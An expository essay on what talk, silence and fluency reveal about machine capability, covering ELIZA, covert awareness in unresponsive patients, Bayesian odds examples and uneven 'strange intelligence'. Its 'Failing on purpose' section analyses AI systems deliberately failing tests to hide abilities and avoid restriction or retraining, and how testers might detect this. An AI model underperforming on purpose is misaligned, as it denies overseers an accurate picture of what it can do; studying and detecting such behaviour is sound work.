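ELIZA shows how little a program needs to hold a conversation. Weizenbaum (1966), who wrote it, explains that the program looks for keywords and rearranges the user's sentence around them. Given "It seems that you hate me", it finds "you" and "me", takes the word between them and puts it into a ready-made question, "What makes you think I hate you?" It would do the same with any other verb. If it finds no keyword, it makes an empty remark or goes back to something the user typed earlier.

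Weizenbaum had the program play a psychotherapist because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing without arousing suspicion. *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967) gives the example of a patient who mentions a boat trip. If the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Users of the program likewise supplied the understanding themselves. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program and knew what it was, but after typing a few sentences to it she asked him to leave the room.

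A language model does far more than ELIZA, so its fluency misleads in a subtler way. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes formal competence from functional competence. Formal competence is knowing the rules and patterns of a language, such as that "the keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet" takes "are", not "is". Functional competence is using language to get things done in the world, which also requires reasoning, knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding people. The paper bases this distinction on brain scans and on people with aphasia, who can lose formal competence and keep much of their functional competence.

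People usually encounter language and thought together, so they tend to assume that anything good at language must be good at thinking. Mahowald and colleagues call this a fallacy, along with the reverse assumption that a machine bad at thinking can't have mastered language. In the 2024 revision of their paper, they judged that models were close to human level in the formal skills of English, such as grammar, but patchy in reasoning and the other functional skills. The formal skills also came early, and in 2019 GPT-2 could already write grammatical sentences that made little sense.

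The functional gap has narrowed much since then. GPT-6 Astra can work out the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people need, and AI systems have proved major new theorems. Mahowald and colleagues had noticed that developers were already adding training for particular skills, because simply predicting more text improved those skills less reliably. The newest models are both fluent and capable, but an observer can't infer capability from fluency, since much weaker models were nearly as fluent.

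### Patients who cannot answer

Doctors have learned not to assume that an unresponsive patient is unaware. Traditionally, they tested for awareness after a severe brain injury by asking the patient to make a movement, which *Can she hear me?* describes as the only reliable sign they had. In 2006, Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned the brain of a 23-year-old woman who was still in a vegetative state five months after her injury. During the scan, they asked her to imagine playing tennis, then walking through her home. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* recounts that her brain responded to each request much as healthy volunteers' brains did.

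Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, studied 241 patients at six hospitals and research centres who showed no visible response to spoken commands. Brain scans or recordings of the brain's electrical activity showed that 60 of them (25 per cent) were following the commands. The proportion ranged from 2 to 45 per cent between centres, and the patients were not a random sample.

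The recordings also miss people who can follow commands. Of another 112 patients in the study who could follow commands or speak at the bedside, only 43 (38 per cent) responded in the recordings. The tasks require several minutes of concentration, and the researchers set strict standards to avoid false alarms. If a doctor thinks there is a one in four chance that a patient can follow commands, and the recordings detect 38 per cent of such patients with no false alarms, a recording with no response lowers that chance only to about one in six.

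The comparison with machines is imperfect because doctors know that these patients could think and speak before they were injured, while a silent machine may never have been able to do either. But in both cases, an observer can conclude little from silence without first checking whether the patient or machine had a way to respond.

### How much talk and silence should count

A similar calculation works for machines. Suppose that 20 per cent of systems are capable, by some agreed standard, and that 90 per cent of these talk, compared with 60 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 systems, 180 of the 200 capable ones talk, as do 480 of the other 800. So 180 of the 660 talking systems are capable, or about 27 per cent. Only 20 of the 340 silent ones are capable, or about 6 per cent.

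Changing the reasons for silence changes the answer:

| Assumption | Chance that a talking system is capable | Chance that a silent system is capable |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of capable systems and 60% of others talk | 27% | 6% |
| No system has a way to talk | No such systems | 20% |
| Half of capable systems choose silence, and 60% of others talk | 17% | 24% |

In the second case, an observer learns nothing about capability from silence, because every system is silent whether or not it is capable. In the third, a silent system is slightly more likely to be capable, and one that talks is less likely to be.

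The general rule uses odds, which here start at 1 to 4:

odds afterwards = odds before × (*C* / *N*)

where *C* is the probability that a capable system would behave in the way observed, and *N* is the probability that a system that isn't capable would. For silence in the first case, *C*/*N* is 10/40, so the odds fall to 1 to 16. In the third case it is 50/40, so they rise to 1.25 to 4.

The figures are invented, but the rule applies to any figures. Under this rule, talk is now very weak evidence because companies train nearly all their large models to talk. *C* and *N* are therefore both close to 1, and hearing a model talk hardly changes the odds. What it says can still be informative, since a capable system is much more likely to solve a new and difficult problem correctly.

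### Short working and quiet models

A model may write only a little reasoning before it answers because the problem was easy, because it stopped before solving it, or because it did most of the work in its hidden states. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) describes written reasoning as a stand-in for how much computation a model uses on a problem. But the length of that reasoning is an unreliable measure when comparing a model like Astra, which can do several steps without writing them down, with one that relies more on writing.

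Accuracy helps to separate these explanations. If a model keeps solving new problems correctly as they get harder, with hardly any written working, it is probably doing the work internally. If its accuracy collapses but recovers when testers ask for longer working, the short text reflected too little reasoning.

When a model has access to a message board but doesn't post, its silence is easier to interpret, because testers know that it can write. Among the models that Eichhorn and colleagues tested, the four that never posted averaged 0.51 when working alone, and the other nine averaged 0.61. Silence was therefore some evidence of lower ability, but not a reliable sign for any one model. A silent model may have had no use for other agents' data, may not have expected a reply, or may have learned in training to work only on its own task.

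### Failing on purpose

A system may also deliberately do badly in a test. Turing expected a machine playing his game to "deliberately introduce mistakes" to confuse the interrogator, because perfect arithmetic would give it away. One of his sample conversations may contain an example. The player takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764, then answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. Similarly, the character that helped GPT-4.5 to pass came with instructions not to show wide knowledge.

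In those cases the aim was to seem human. A system might also hide an ability because it expected people to restrict or retrain it if they found out. Suppose that 95 per cent of capable systems and 10 per cent of others would pass a test if they tried, and that 20 per cent of systems are capable, as before. A failure then lowers the chance that a system is capable to about 1 per cent. If half of the capable systems fail on purpose, a failure lowers that chance only to about 13 per cent.

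Passing is still good evidence of ability in both cases. It raises the chance that a system is capable to 70 per cent if all the systems try, and to 54 per cent if half of the capable ones don't. Hiding an ability is much easier than faking one, although a system can sometimes fake one by cheating or by having seen the answers before.

Testers can sometimes detect deliberate failure. Someone who guesses on 100 true-or-false questions will get about 50 right, so a score of 10 would almost certainly mean that the person knew many of the answers and avoided them. A more careful system would aim for 50, and testers would then need other evidence, such as whether its score rises when a high score benefits it. An observer who suspects deliberate failure also needs to consider what the system could gain by it, because otherwise any weak system could be mistaken for a strong one that is hiding its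 ability.

### Strange intelligence

Even a system performing as well as it can may have very uneven abilities. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) use the term "familiar intelligence" for minds that work like typical human ones. They expect AI to have "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman ability at some tasks with mistakes that few people would make.

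Chilson and Schwitzgebel start from a definition of intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in different environments. There are countless goals and environments, and a system can be good at some and bad at others. Putting all systems on one scale requires deciding how much each task counts, and they think any such choice is arbitrary. Legg and Hutter's formula produces a single number by giving simple environments more weight, but other weights would produce a different ranking.

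Chilson and Schwitzgebel's main example is software that identifies objects in photographs. Changes too small for a person to see can make the software give absurd answers, such as mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle. Critics have taken such mistakes as proof that it understands nothing. But in 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that these programs were responding consistently to real patterns in the images that people can't see. People fall for optical illusions, which might look ridiculous to another kind of mind, and nobody concludes that people lack intelligence.

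This contradicts Descartes's second test. He noted that a clock measures time better than any person, and took such uneven skill as a sign that a thing acts without reason. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply, in effect, that humans are uneven too, since they can't calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads or survive in most of the universe. They also caution enthusiasts that a high IQ score may be evidence of a person's other abilities but doesn't justify the same conclusion about a machine.

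One bizarre mistake proves little about a system's general ability. Defenders of a system could abuse this point by calling every failure strange, but failures across hundreds of varied tasks show that its abilities are narrow. A single type of mistake can also matter a great deal in practice. For example, a driverless car that occasionally misreads stop signs is dangerous however well it does everything else.

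### What to measure instead

Under this definition, the direct way to measure intelligence is to give a system many different goals and record what it achieves. Some tasks should need no words, like the games in ARC-AGI-3, and the score should depend on the result, not on how well the system explains it. Yudkowsky's measure can express in bits how unlikely each result would be by chance, as long as testers also count the attempts.

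Testers can then run the same tasks with and without a language channel. Suppose a machine completes 80 of 100 tasks when it can send and receive messages, and 60 when it can't. Messages help it with about 20 tasks. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 were about equally good alone, but only Argon gained much from the message board. A test under only one condition would have missed one of these two facts.

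If a machine completes 60 tasks with or without messages, it may be unable to use messages, or messages may not help with those tasks. Ann and Ben's two-door game could help settle which, because no plan wins it more than half the time without a message. If two copies of the machine have a free channel and plenty of practice but still win only half their games, they aren't using the channel effectively.

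Stopping a system from exchanging messages tests only the role of language in its dealings with others. Forbidding it to write out its working, as testers did with Astra, tests the role of language in its thinking. Testing the role of language as a source of knowledge would require a comparison with a similar system trained without text.

Testers can still study a machine that never sends a message by observing its choices. The method of Richens and colleagues can recover an agent's model of the world from those choices alone, if the agent is competent at enough goals. Researchers can also look for knowledge in a machine's hidden states, much as doctors look for responses in brain recordings. Finding nothing would be weak evidence that the knowledge is absent until they had tried the same method on machines known to have it and counted how often the method failed to find it.
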